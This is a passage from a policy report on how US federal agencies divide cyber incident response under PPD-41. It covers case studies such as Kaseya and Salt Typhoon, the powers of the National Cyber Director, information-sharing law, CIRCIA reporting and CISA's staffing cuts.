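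Threat response produced the clearest success. Colonial had paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and the FBI traced most of it. On June 7, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco, who had introduced PPD-41 five years earlier, announced that the government had seized 63.7 bitcoin. The price had fallen, so this was worth about $2.3 million. She thanked Colonial for notifying the FBI quickly.

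### Kaseya

The Florida software company Kaseya makes a product that technology contractors use to manage their clients' computers. On July 2, 2021, just before a holiday weekend, the criminal group REvil used flaws in this product to spread ransomware to between 800 and 1,500 businesses. Many were small firms that had never heard of Kaseya. In Sweden, the grocery chain Coop closed hundreds of stores because its cash registers stopped working.

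Kaseya sought federal help soon after discovering the attack. The FBI and CISA published joint advice for victims that weekend, and President Joe Biden told the intelligence agencies to find out who was responsible. The Congressional Research Service found four attacks for which the government formed a Unified Coordination Group, and this wasn't one of them.

The FBI soon gained access to REvil's servers and obtained a key that could unlock the victims' files. That September, The Washington Post reported that the bureau had held the key for almost three weeks before giving it to Kaseya on July 21. Some businesses had already rebuilt their systems by then. One Maryland contractor told the newspaper that it had spent more than a month restoring the systems of about 120 clients.

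The FBI had planned an operation to disrupt REvil, and releasing the key could have alerted the group that someone was inside its servers. A successful operation might have spared many future victims. When senators asked about the delay, FBI director Christopher Wray also said that agencies made such decisions together and that it took time to develop and test a tool that victims could safely use.

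Both reasons are legitimate, but neither fully explains the delay. REvil's websites went offline on July 13, before the FBI could carry out its plan, and the victims waited another eight days. Testing may explain some of this, since a faulty tool can destroy files, but the security firm Emsisoft told the Post it had needed only about ten minutes to put the key into a tool it already had.

Investigators wanted to protect their access to the criminals, while victims wanted their files back. This was a much harsher version of the disagreement over whether to copy or rebuild an infected server. PPD-41 requires officials to balance the two aims, but they could do so and still decide to withhold the decryption key.

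According to the Post, other agencies agreed to the delay, partly because the damage seemed less severe than they had first feared, so the FBI did not simply overrule CISA. Coordination may therefore have worked as PPD-41 intended and still left the victims worse off. The victims had no say because they did not know a decision was being made. Putting investigators and the people who help victims in the same agency would not have removed the conflict between their goals, though it might have made one official answerable for the result.

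### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers working for the Chinese government. They broke into American telecommunications companies and spied through them. In November 2024, CISA and the FBI confirmed in a joint statement that hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised private communications (CISA, 2024). The hackers' targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were running for president and vice president.

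Unlike in the SolarWinds case, a federal agency, the FBI, found at least some of this activity. It and CISA then notified the companies and offered technical help, according to the agencies' first announcement, reproduced in WaterISAC's *Joint Statement by FBI and CISA on PRC Activity Targeting Telecommunications* (2024). Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that their investigation had begun in late spring. The public learned of the breach from news reports in early October, and the White House formed a UCG that month.

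Agencies can work together without a UCG, and the FBI and CISA evidently did, so the gap of several months between the start of an investigation and a UCG may be less serious than it looks. They later ran a joint campaign to notify victims, and Defense One (2025) reported that hundreds of organizations had received warnings of a possible compromise in December 2024. CISA, NSA and the FBI also published detailed technical advice with foreign partners, including an advisory that CISA (2025) released in August, based on investigations in several countries.

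Getting the hackers out was much harder. In December 2024, officials told The Record that they could not say with certainty that the hackers were gone, because they still did not know how far the breach extended. The evidence since then has been mixed:

- In May 2025, industry representatives said that the networks were clear. People who knew about the investigations were unconvinced, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025).
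- Later in 2025, Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, said in CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official* that the hackers were "largely contained" and dormant in the networks. He counted nine American telecom victims.
- In December 2025, Senator Warner said that he believed they were still inside and that intelligence agencies had given him conflicting assessments, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025).
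- In February 2026, the FBI's Michael Machtinger said in CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) that the threat was "still very much ongoing" and that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries.
- In August 2026, a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms still had equipment, data center space or network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*.

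Some of these statements are compatible. If hackers are dormant, one agency can truthfully report that it has seen no recent theft while another believes they are still there. But ODNI is supposed to reconcile such reports, and more than a year after the breach became public, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee was still getting conflicting ones. This is some evidence that the division of responsibility failed, but the reports may also conflict because nobody can be sure a large, old network is clean. Leatherman explained that the longer hackers are in a network, the more ways they create to stay there.

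The companies' own work seems to have mattered a great deal. T-Mobile largely avoided a widespread breach because its staff spotted the intrusion early. In 2024 its security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Washington state and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Machtinger claimed that companies that worked with the FBI and CISA early limited the damage most successfully. That may be true, but companies with capable security teams may also be most willing to call the government.

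The clearest federal failure began two years earlier, in June 2022, when CISA received a report it had commissioned that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reported that CISA withheld it from the public for four years and that the government did not address its findings. Senator Ron Wyden argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. This is possible but far from certain. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not entered the networks through an old phone-signaling system, one of the report's concerns, though one of the officials said they had used it for early reconnaissance.

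CISA is the sector agency for communications, so the warning had reached the right place, and it is hard to blame the division of responsibilities for this. The agency did not publish the warning or fix the problem, and it lacked the power to order phone companies to fix it. The Congressional Research Service also found that the federal emergency framework for communications was nearly a decade old and gave duties to organizations that no longer existed.

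The law has not become much stronger since. The Federal Communications Commission adopted security requirements for telecom companies in January 2025 and reversed them that November. In September 2026, Warner and Senator Ted Cruz proposed a group of companies and agencies to write voluntary best practices, according to Starks (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*.

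### The outages of November 2026

On November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Workers had been replacing copper wire with fiber optic cable at a facility in Arkansas, and the change flooded an older system with data. Over the next few days, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions at several banks, an internal update disrupted some Apple services, and a classified NSA network slowed during maintenance, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). Microsoft's Outlook email service also failed around the world. Many people suspected a foreign attack.

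Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, was one of several officials who offered reassurance. On November 17 he said his agency had found no sign of malicious activity behind the grounding of flights. But Starks (2026) reported in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* that Andersen answered further questions about the grounding by pointing to comments by the secretaries of Homeland Security and Transportation, and referred a question about NSA's network to the Defense Department. Other departments did own those systems, but anyone who wanted a single account of the week's events would not have got it from the head of CISA.

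The next day, the White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) featured two other officials, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Clayton also testified before a House committee, alongside Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia. Raia said that the FBI's cyber teams had worked on the investigations "from day one" and found no evidence of an attack. Clayton said there was no evidence of one in the intelligence either, and suggested that organizations were updating their systems more often, partly because of advances in computing.

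This was roughly the division in PPD-41, with the FBI, Homeland Security and ODNI each represented. Their message had been less consistent before the hearing. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reported that Mullin and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had given varying explanations for the grounding, and that Mullin had said on television that AI might be responsible. At the hearing, Mullin said he was "98 percent confident" that foreign adversaries had nothing to do with it. The White House removed its National Cyber Director that week.

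Officials gave no public sign that they used PPD-41. They did not announce a UCG or a severity rating, though they did not have to. The directive could have applied even without an attacker, because a nationwide halt to flights plausibly harms the economy and public confidence. The FBI and the intelligence agencies could do little more than rule out an attack. The airlines and banks needed the owners of the broken systems to repair them, and the public needed one reliable explanation. If the Cyber Response Group met to plan public statements, it did not prevent them from conflicting.

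### Which functions worked in which case

The judgments in this table are based on public evidence, which is most limited for intelligence support. The last column separates failures caused by the division of responsibility from other failures.

| Incident | UCG | Threat response | Asset response | Intelligence support | Main failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SolarWinds | Yes | Worked after a private firm found the breach | Fast orders to agencies, but a long recovery | Helped identify Russia | Detection: months unnoticed. Division: slow sharing, unclear leadership. Resources: missing data |
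| Microsoft Exchange | Yes, with companies | Worked, and removed web shells from victims' servers | Worked, with much help from Microsoft | Helped identify China | Detection: researchers found the flaws first. Division: slow sharing |
| Colonial Pipeline | Unclear | Recovered most of the bitcoin | Limited, because CISA lacked technical details | Little public evidence | Law: CISA could not demand information |
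| Kaseya | None known | Obtained the key, but REvil vanished before the planned operation | Early advice, but a late key | Little public evidence | Division: investigation and recovery conflicted |
| Salt Typhoon | Yes | Found intrusions, but has not shown that the hackers are gone | Warned many victims, but could not order repairs | Conflicting assessments | Law: weak security duties. CISA's own inaction: the 2022 warning. Division: no agreed picture |
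| November 2026 outages | None known | Found no attack | Little visible role | Found no sign of a foreign attack | Division: inconsistent public explanations |

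## Why did Congress add a National Cyber Director, and what can the office do?

PPD-41 sends disputes that agencies cannot settle to the Cyber Response Group, which the White House cybersecurity coordinator chaired. In May 2018, less than two years after President Obama issued the directive, President Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, abolished the coordinator's post. Congress responded in January 2021 by passing a law that created the post of National Cyber Director.

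### The coordinator's post and its abolition

Sources disagree about which president created the coordinator post. Bing's *Bolton eliminates White House cybersecurity coordinator position* traces it to George W. Bush, while GAO's *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024) dates it to December 2009, Obama's first year in office. Bush's White House had cybersecurity staff, but no one person led them. According to The Cipher Brief, one office handled infrastructure protection, another handled parts of response and recovery, and separate NSC staff handled offense and intelligence. Work late in Bush's presidency led toward a single coordinator, and Obama then appointed one.

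The coordinator was an adviser on the NSC staff with no statutory powers. In 2010, GAO found that the coordinator's authority and capacity to create a coherent national approach were still under development.

Rob Joyce, the last coordinator, had run the NSA's elite hacking unit. He left on May 11, 2018, and four days later an aide to Bolton told NSC staff that nobody would succeed him. The aide said the NSC already had two senior directors for cybersecurity, so coordination was "already a core capability" and the post was "another layer of bureaucracy" (Fox 47 News, *White House National Security Council to cut cyber coordinator role*, reprinting CNN). A spokesman added that the two directors sat near each other and could coordinate in real time (Reuters, *Trump scraps cyber czar post after first appointee leaves*, 2018).

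Bolton had a reasonable point, because most of the work in an incident happens outside the White House. The Cipher Brief's *Keeping the Role of the White House Cyber Security Coordinator in Perspective* defended him on this ground, noting that Homeland Security had led the response to the WannaCry ransomware without relying on the coordinator. But the coordinator mattered most when agencies disagreed, and two senior directors of equal rank could disagree too. Someone above them would then have to decide, probably Bolton or his deputy, who also had the rest of national security to handle.

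Bolton also seems not to have consulted widely. Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told senators on the day of the announcement that she had not discussed the decision with him. Representative Robin Kelly later complained at the House Oversight Committee's *GAO High Risk Focus* (2018) hearing that the decision went against earlier GAO advice that a White House coordinator develop a national strategy.

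The Cyber Response Group could still have a chair after the coordinator position was abolished, because the annex to PPD-41 gives that role to the coordinator "or an equivalent successor." NSC staff told GAO that the senior director of their cyber directorate had taken over the coordinator's duties, but did not describe those duties.

### Nobody clearly in charge of the strategy

In a 2020 study, GAO counted 23 federal entities with cybersecurity roles and asked who was responsible for making them carry out the national cyber strategy that the White House issued in September 2018.

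The NSC's plan for the strategy divided the work into 191 activities and named a lead for each, so the agencies did have assignments. GAO found that the follow-up was much weaker:

- The plan had no goals or timelines for 46 activities.
- It identified the resources needed for only 31. Agencies could leave this out if they thought their existing budgets would cover the work.
- NSC staff were supposed to keep a "significant interest" in 53 of the activities, but they could not tell GAO what that meant.
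- An agency could stop reporting on an activity if it decided that the work was ongoing and had no discrete goals.

NSC staff said that they checked in with agencies periodically and that agencies were responsible for determining the status of their own work. GAO concluded that it was unclear which official could hold the agencies to account. It suggested that Congress create a White House leadership position with enough authority to do so, "for example, over budgets and resources."

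### The case for a director and the case against

By then a commission had designed such a post. Congress had created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to propose a new national approach to cyberattacks. Its members included legislators, outside appointees, and officials from ODNI, Homeland Security, the Defense Department and the FBI. In March 2020 it recommended a National Cyber Director who would advise the president, lead coordination of strategy and defensive operations, and speak for the government on cybersecurity. In testimony to the House, the commission presented the post as a way to make both policymaking and implementation more coherent (Cyberspace Solarium Commission).

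Bolton's decision was only part of the motive. John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who had worked on the commission's staff, argued that the deeper problem was that each president could decide whether to have a senior cyber official at all. In *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work* (2021), they pointed out that Congress had faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when President Richard Nixon abolished his science advisory committee. Congress later created a White House science office by law.

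Other supporters thought even the old post had been too weak. Michael Daniel, who held it under Obama, told The Cipher Brief that restoring it would not be enough. A stronger coordinator might help because, according to testimony held by the National Security Archive, agencies have little incentive to keep coordinating over the long term, and poor central coordination hinders incident response.

The commission also wanted the Senate to confirm the director, so that Congress would have someone to question. Senator Angus King, a co-chair, called this having "one throat to choke." Representative Mike Gallagher, the other co-chair, told MeriTalk that the members had debated Senate confirmation in at least three meetings and that not all of them agreed with the final proposal.

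Senate confirmation had a drawback. NSC staff rarely testify before Congress, and Andrew Grotto, a former NSC senior director for cyber policy, worried that a president might exclude a Senate-confirmed adviser from sensitive discussions. Costello and Montgomery replied that presidents do not keep the secretary of defense at a distance just because Congress can call him to testify. That answer is fair for an official the president cannot do without, but it is less reassuring for a new adviser whose work the NSC staff could also do.

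Reitinger (2020) argued in *Establishing a National Cyber Director Would Be a Mistake* that the post would solve few problems and create many. In GovCIO's *National Cyber Director Would be a ‘Quarterback’ For Cybersecurity Efforts*, former Representative Mike Rogers, who supported the post, answered the complaint about bureaucracy by saying that the bill would focus government rather than expand it.

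The best argument against the post came from a comparison with the Director of National Intelligence, a position Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An article in War on the Rocks found little evidence that this director had substantially improved intelligence, because the job combined broad responsibilities with limited powers. The law prevented the director from overriding the secretary of defense, who controlled the largest intelligence agencies. Any real influence came from the director's relationship with the president. The comparison suggests that creating an office would not by itself make agencies cooperate, though it doesn't show that a cyber director would fail or address the argument about permanence.

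Congress created the post in section 1752 of the annual defense authorization act, which became law on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto of the whole act.

### The powers in the statute

The bill introduced in 2020 would have had the director develop the national cyber strategy, according to Security Magazine. The final version gives the director a more modest role, advising on the strategy's development and leading the coordination of its implementation. The following table summarizes the main duties in the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section.

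| Subject | What the director can do | Where the power ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Serve as the president's principal adviser on coordinating cybersecurity policy, and advise the NSC and agencies | The president can ask someone else, and nobody has to take the advice |
| Strategy | Monitor how well agencies carry it out, and recommend changes to their policies, staffing and organization | Agency heads decide whether to make the changes |
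| Budgets | Review agencies' yearly proposals and tell agency heads whether they fit the strategy | The director cannot change a proposal or move money |
| Incidents | Lead work on response plans, see that agencies practice and update them, and ensure that the response follows them | The president approves the plans, and the director cannot order an agency to act |
| Companies | Consult business leaders on cybersecurity and emerging technology | Companies do not have to provide information or follow advice |
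| Congress | Report every year on threats, the state of the country's cybersecurity and agencies' progress | A report does not oblige an agency to do anything |

Of the office's duties, those for incident response most closely resemble PPD-41. The response plans are supposed to have clear lines of authority, let officials at a suitable level make decisions, and coordinate defensive work with offensive operations. But Congress wrote its own definition of the incidents they cover instead of using PPD-41's definition of a significant cyber incident. Congress's definition includes attacks that seriously disrupt federal systems or critical infrastructure, large thefts of money or trade secrets, and other significant threats to national security or the economy. Most serious incidents would meet both definitions.

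Congress also let the director issue rules and regulations needed to carry out the job. This authority is unusual for a White House adviser, and Grotto (2021), in *How to Make the National Cyber Director Position Work*, called it potentially powerful. But the lawyer Devin DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, argued that a rule can help the director perform a duty Congress assigned but cannot create a new power over agencies or companies. DeBacker's reading seems right, since the statute limits the rules to the director's existing functions.

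The director can hire up to 75 people outside the normal civil service rules and borrow staff from other agencies for up to three years. This may be the office's largest practical gain over the old coordinator, because monitoring dozens of agencies requires staff.

### The powers Congress withheld

The same section preserves the authority of every agency head and bars the director from interfering with or directing criminal and national security investigations, searches and seizures, operations to disrupt attackers, military operations, diplomacy and intelligence work. It also does not let the director change the classification of intelligence, which can matter when a company needs a warning based on secret sources.

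These limits cover many of the decisions that caused trouble in real attacks. In the Kaseya case, for example, a director could have urged the FBI to release its decryption key sooner and taken the argument to the president. But ordering the release would probably have counted as interfering with an investigation or a disruption operation.

The list of barred activities does not mention asset response, but the director still cannot command CISA, because the general protection for agencies covers its authority. Costello and Montgomery expected CISA to coordinate operations while the director handled plans and strategy. They thought the director could help CISA persuade other departments to cooperate, a longstanding weakness of the agency.

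A president can give the director more power without a new law. DeBacker explained that because the Senate confirms the director, the president can delegate presidential authority to the post in ways not possible with most White House aides. The director could then, for instance, approve response plans without sending them to the president, or use emergency economic powers to make companies report foreign cyberattacks. The president can also ignore the director or leave the post empty.

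The office's lack of independent power may even make it harder for Congress to oversee. DeBacker concluded that the executive branch would protect the director from congressional inquiries much as it protects other close advisers, and that the public could not use the Freedom of Information Act to request the office's records. Costello and Montgomery thought the act did broadly apply but expected its exceptions to cover much of the office's work. Either way, the director, King's "one throat to choke," could decline to answer many questions and did not control the agencies that Congress wanted to ask about.

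### Two cyber leaders in Biden's White House

President Biden announced a second cyber post before he took office. Anne Neuberger, an NSA official, became deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. She worked inside the NSC, while the National Cyber Director's office was outside it.

The director's job overlapped considerably with Neuberger's. Grotto noted that most of the director's duties duplicated work that the NSC staff or the Office of Management and Budget already did, and asked who would "coordinate the coordinators." Costello and Montgomery suggested that Neuberger would develop strategy and the director would carry it out. They divided incident response more awkwardly. The director would lead the coordinated response to major attacks, but in support of Neuberger, who was responsible for coordinating the response overall.

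The commission wanted the president to update PPD-41 and put the director in charge of the Cyber Response Group. After Biden created Neuberger's post, Costello and Montgomery thought it far more likely that the director and Neuberger would share responsibility for the group. The White House has never published such an update, and the public text still refers to the coordinator whom Bolton removed.

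Timing helped Neuberger too. Grotto had suggested giving the director the SolarWinds response as a first task, because a crisis can help a new official build relationships and authority. But Biden had no director when he took office in January, so Neuberger led that response and later the one to Microsoft Exchange. The Washington Times (2021) reported that in April 2021, three months after the new law, the leaders of the Senate Homeland Security Committee were still asking the administration for a list of who was responsible for what in federal cybersecurity. Some experts saw no hurry to fill the post. Christopher Krebs, CISA's former director, disagreed with the lawmakers pressing Biden to name a director, according to Defense One's *Experts Torn on Proper Role of National Cyber Director* (2021).

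### The record of Chris Inglis and Harry Coker

The Senate confirmed Chris Inglis, who had been a member of the Solarium Commission, as the first director in June 2021. Congress had authorized his staff but not the money to pay them, and by August the White House had found only $250,000, enough for a few people. An infrastructure law later that year provided $21 million, according to *United States National Cyber Director*, an encyclopedia article.

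The office's main product was the National Cybersecurity Strategy, which the White House published in March 2023, a few weeks after Inglis resigned. The strategy set out 27 objectives, including security requirements for critical infrastructure and more legal responsibility for companies that sell insecure software. Kemba Walden then led the office as acting director for about ten months. In June, GAO's *Launching and Implementing the National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) warned that a key leadership role was vacant just as agencies needed direction. In July, the office published a plan that divided the strategy into 69 initiatives. The Senate confirmed Harry Coker, a former executive director of NSA, as director in December.

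This plan was better than the one GAO had criticized in 2020. Every initiative had a responsible agency and a completion date. ONCD met monthly with the officials leading the work and could take disagreements to assistant or deputy secretaries. Its staff told GAO that agencies had finished 10 of the 11 initiatives due by the end of September 2023. GAO had planned to recommend clearer arrangements for coordinating work and resolving conflicts, but it dropped the recommendation after ONCD described how its arrangements worked.

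In its February 2024 report, GAO still found two important gaps. First, ONCD measured whether agencies completed tasks on time, which did not show whether anyone had become safer. ONCD replied that good measures of outcomes did not yet exist in cybersecurity. GAO suggested several measures, such as counting the government's operations against hackers, and noted that the Treasury already tracked ransomware incidents, which had a reported value of about $886 million in 2021.

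ONCD objected that GAO's examples also measured activity rather than results. ONCD was right about the number of operations, since the government could run more of them without reducing attacks. The Treasury's figure is closer to a result, although it could rise simply because more victims report. ONCD accepted the recommendation to develop better measures where possible.

The other gap was that neither the strategy nor the plan estimated the cost of any initiative, even those that required agencies to hire lawyers or set up new offices. ONCD refused to provide estimates because budget rules restricted agencies from revealing future spending plans. It preferred to rely on a joint memorandum with the Office of Management and Budget, which set priorities for agencies' budgets. The memorandum was a sensible use of the director's review power, and co-signing it with the budget office probably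 gave it more weight. But agencies cannot easily plan for work without a cost estimate, and the 2018 strategy had the same problem.

Incident planning went less well. Under the 2023 plan, CISA was to lead an update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. Congress had made the director responsible for ensuring that such plans stayed current, but the update never got past CISA's draft. The change of administration explains some of the delay, so ONCD is not entirely to blame.

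By this time, GAO had marked its 2020 suggestion to Congress as implemented, though Congress had only partly followed it. GAO had suggested authority over budgets and resources, but Congress had provided authority only to review budgets and give advice.

### Does the office depend on the president's confidence?

Before there was a director, Costello and Montgomery wrote that the post did not have the powers it needed "through legislation alone." They said the director had many responsibilities but few powers apart from those the president already held, and would be effective only with access to the president and the president's confidence. Congress had done this deliberately, they said, because it usually lets presidents decide how to use their advisers.

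The legal half of their claim is well supported. DeBacker reviewed the director's duties one by one and found no significant independent authority beyond the power to hire staff. Grotto, who had worked on the NSC staff and had no part in designing the post, also concluded that the director could advise and coordinate but could not command.

It's harder to test whether the president's confidence decides how much the director can do, because outsiders rarely know what a president thinks of an adviser. One clue comes from the 2023 strategy. Congress had made the director responsible for leading coordination of its implementation, but the White House had ONCD do this under NSC staff oversight. Biden could have chosen a different arrangement without asking Congress. His choice made the director less independent than the statute alone suggests.

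In August 2025 Montgomery, who had helped create the office, and his colleague Annie Fixler wrote that it "has not performed up to expectations," especially in making federal policy coherent. They attributed this to the difficulty of the job and to turf wars within the president's own executive office (Mitchell (2025), in *National security group urges new cyber director to take charge*). Their disappointment is credible because both had campaigned for the office. Their explanation deserves more caution because it lets them blame the White House rather than the office's design, though it fits the overlap between the director's job and Neuberger's.

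Presidential confidence explains only part of the office's influence. Through the 2023 plan, the office got agencies to accept deadlines and attend monthly meetings, and much of that work took place under an acting director. A permanent staff with a clear assignment can apparently accomplish something even without a confirmed leader. Grotto thought a White House coordinator also needed a clear mission, political skill and an early problem to solve. Inglis started without a clear division of work between his office and the NSC, and Neuberger was already handling the early problem.

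The statute made the office permanent, unlike the coordinator's position, but did not guarantee a confirmed director. Trump nominated Sean Cairncross less than a month into his second term, and the Senate did not confirm him until August. Some experts expected the office to gain power under Trump, according to The Record's *White House cyber director’s office set for more power under Trump*.

Cairncross came from political and business leadership rather than cybersecurity. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) recounts that at his confirmation hearing he acknowledged having no technical background in the field and pointed instead to his experience at organizations that hackers had targeted. Inglis endorsed him, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin on August 2, 2025.

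## What did the arrangement need besides assigned roles?

A lead agency can do little about an attack unless it hears about it and has staff to send. It also needs offices that work with other agencies and with companies, and it may repeat its mistakes if nobody investigates them. PPD-41 provides little of this, so the agencies have depended on laws, yearly budgets, and bodies that presidents and cabinet secretaries set up. Most of these supports weakened in 2025, and only some had begun to recover by December 2026.

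### Legal protection for sharing

A company that finds hackers in its network often knows something useful to others, such as the address of the server the hackers are using. Its lawyers may advise against passing this on, because customers could sue over shared data and regulators could object to competitors exchanging information. Congress tried to remove these worries with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Sharing is voluntary under the act, which protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with each other. The act also requires agencies to have procedures for sharing what they know with outsiders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.

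People usually call the act "CISA 2015," but the name is unrelated to the agency CISA, which Congress created three years later.

Congress gave the protections a ten-year life and has since renewed them only for short periods:

- They expired on September 30, 2025. Congress restored them on November 12, in the bill that ended a government shutdown, but only through January 30, 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*
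- They lapsed again for a few days. A funding package in early February extended them through September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026).
- A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

Hardly anyone in Washington opposes the act itself. The administration wants a long-term renewal, and a House committee voted unanimously for one lasting until 2035. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups pressed Congress in November to extend the protections. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call that he would support a long-term renewal only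 with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Senator Gary Peters, the committee's top Democrat, accused him of confusing the act with the agency, whose contacts with those companies under President Biden had angered Paul.

Paul will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Peters is retiring, but the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

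The lapses seem to have done less damage than predicted. Michael Daniel, the former White House coordinator, now leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. His members had already decided to share, so he may be seeing the least affected companies. It is also hard to count the threat warnings that companies withheld because their lawyers were cautious.

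The need for sharing has since grown. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed to the thousands of software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found and argued that the government could not keep up with such developments without protected sharing. Daniel thought the act's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but wanted Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks".

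### A reporting law still waiting for its rule

When sharing is voluntary, the government depends on companies choosing to report incidents. After the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It will require companies in critical infrastructure to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

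The duty does not begin until CISA finishes a rule defining which companies and incidents it covers. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, traced the delay. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and many commenters wanted it to cover less and fit better with other agencies' rules. The agency missed the legal deadline of October 2025. It sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

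SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed part of the rule's delay to a shutdown of Homeland Security. The shutdown cannot account for most of the delay, since the act is now more than four and a half years old.

Had the rule applied in 2021, Colonial would have owed CISA a report by May 10, three days after it found the ransom note. A report that early might not have contained many of the technical details CISA was waiting for, but CISA would not have had to rely on the FBI to learn of the attack. The rule would not have shortened the months in which SolarWinds' customers did not know they had been hacked.

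The act also reopened the argument over which agency victims should report to first. Shortly before it passed, Lisa Monaco, by then deputy attorney general, and FBI director Christopher Wray objected to having companies report to CISA and not directly to the FBI. Congress kept CISA as the recipient, so the law still depends on the agencies cooperating to share the reports.

### One attack, several reports

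A utility may have to report a single incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident, according to the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. In 2023 Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements already in force, administered by 22 agencies.

Suppose the invented hospital chain, whose screens filled with ransom notes at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, is publicly traded and covered by CIRCIA's rule. It would have to report the attack to CISA by about 2 a.m. on Tuesday. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, it would also have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the attack was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. If it decided this on Monday, it would have until Friday. If the attackers had taken the records of 500 or more patients, it would also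 have to notify those patients and the health department within 60 days.

These duties overlap, but one form could not easily replace them. CISA wants details early so it can warn other hospitals, and it can keep those details confidential. Investors need to know what the attack will cost, but an SEC filing is public, so the attackers can read it too. The attorney general can delay a filing that would seriously endanger national security or public safety, which gives the Justice Department another decision to make in the first week.

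CIRCIA lets a company skip the report to CISA if it must give another agency substantially similar information within a similar time and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. The value of this exception depends on how many agreements CISA signs. Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

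### A smaller CISA

More reports will help only if CISA has people to read them. The agency has lost about a third of its staff since President Trump returned to office. *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing in November 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin put the cuts at 1,000 people and $385 million.

The administration mainly argued that CISA had strayed from its job. In its May 2025 budget proposal, which sought a cut of $491 million, the White House said the agency should concentrate on defending federal networks and critical infrastructure, and accused it of taking part in censorship. The administration also wanted states and local governments to take on more of the work. Critics see retaliation. *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) described the agency as a target of Trump's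 anger because it had helped debunk his claims that the 2020 election was rigged.

The censorship argument cannot justify cuts on this scale, because only a small part of CISA's staff had worked on misinformation. The cuts also affected the work that the White House said it wanted to protect. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that CISA has scaled back its help to critical infrastructure operators. Daniel said that companies were receiving fewer alerts from the agency, which he blamed on lower staffing and funding.

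CISA is hiring again. In September it was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). By late November about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security checks, and the agency planned at least 600 more hires (Sabin, 2026, *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era*). Together these would roughly match the number Slotkin said it had lost. But the candidates are not yet employees, and new recruits won't have their predecessors' contacts at power companies and hospitals. These gaps matter more now that CISA also has AI work to do.

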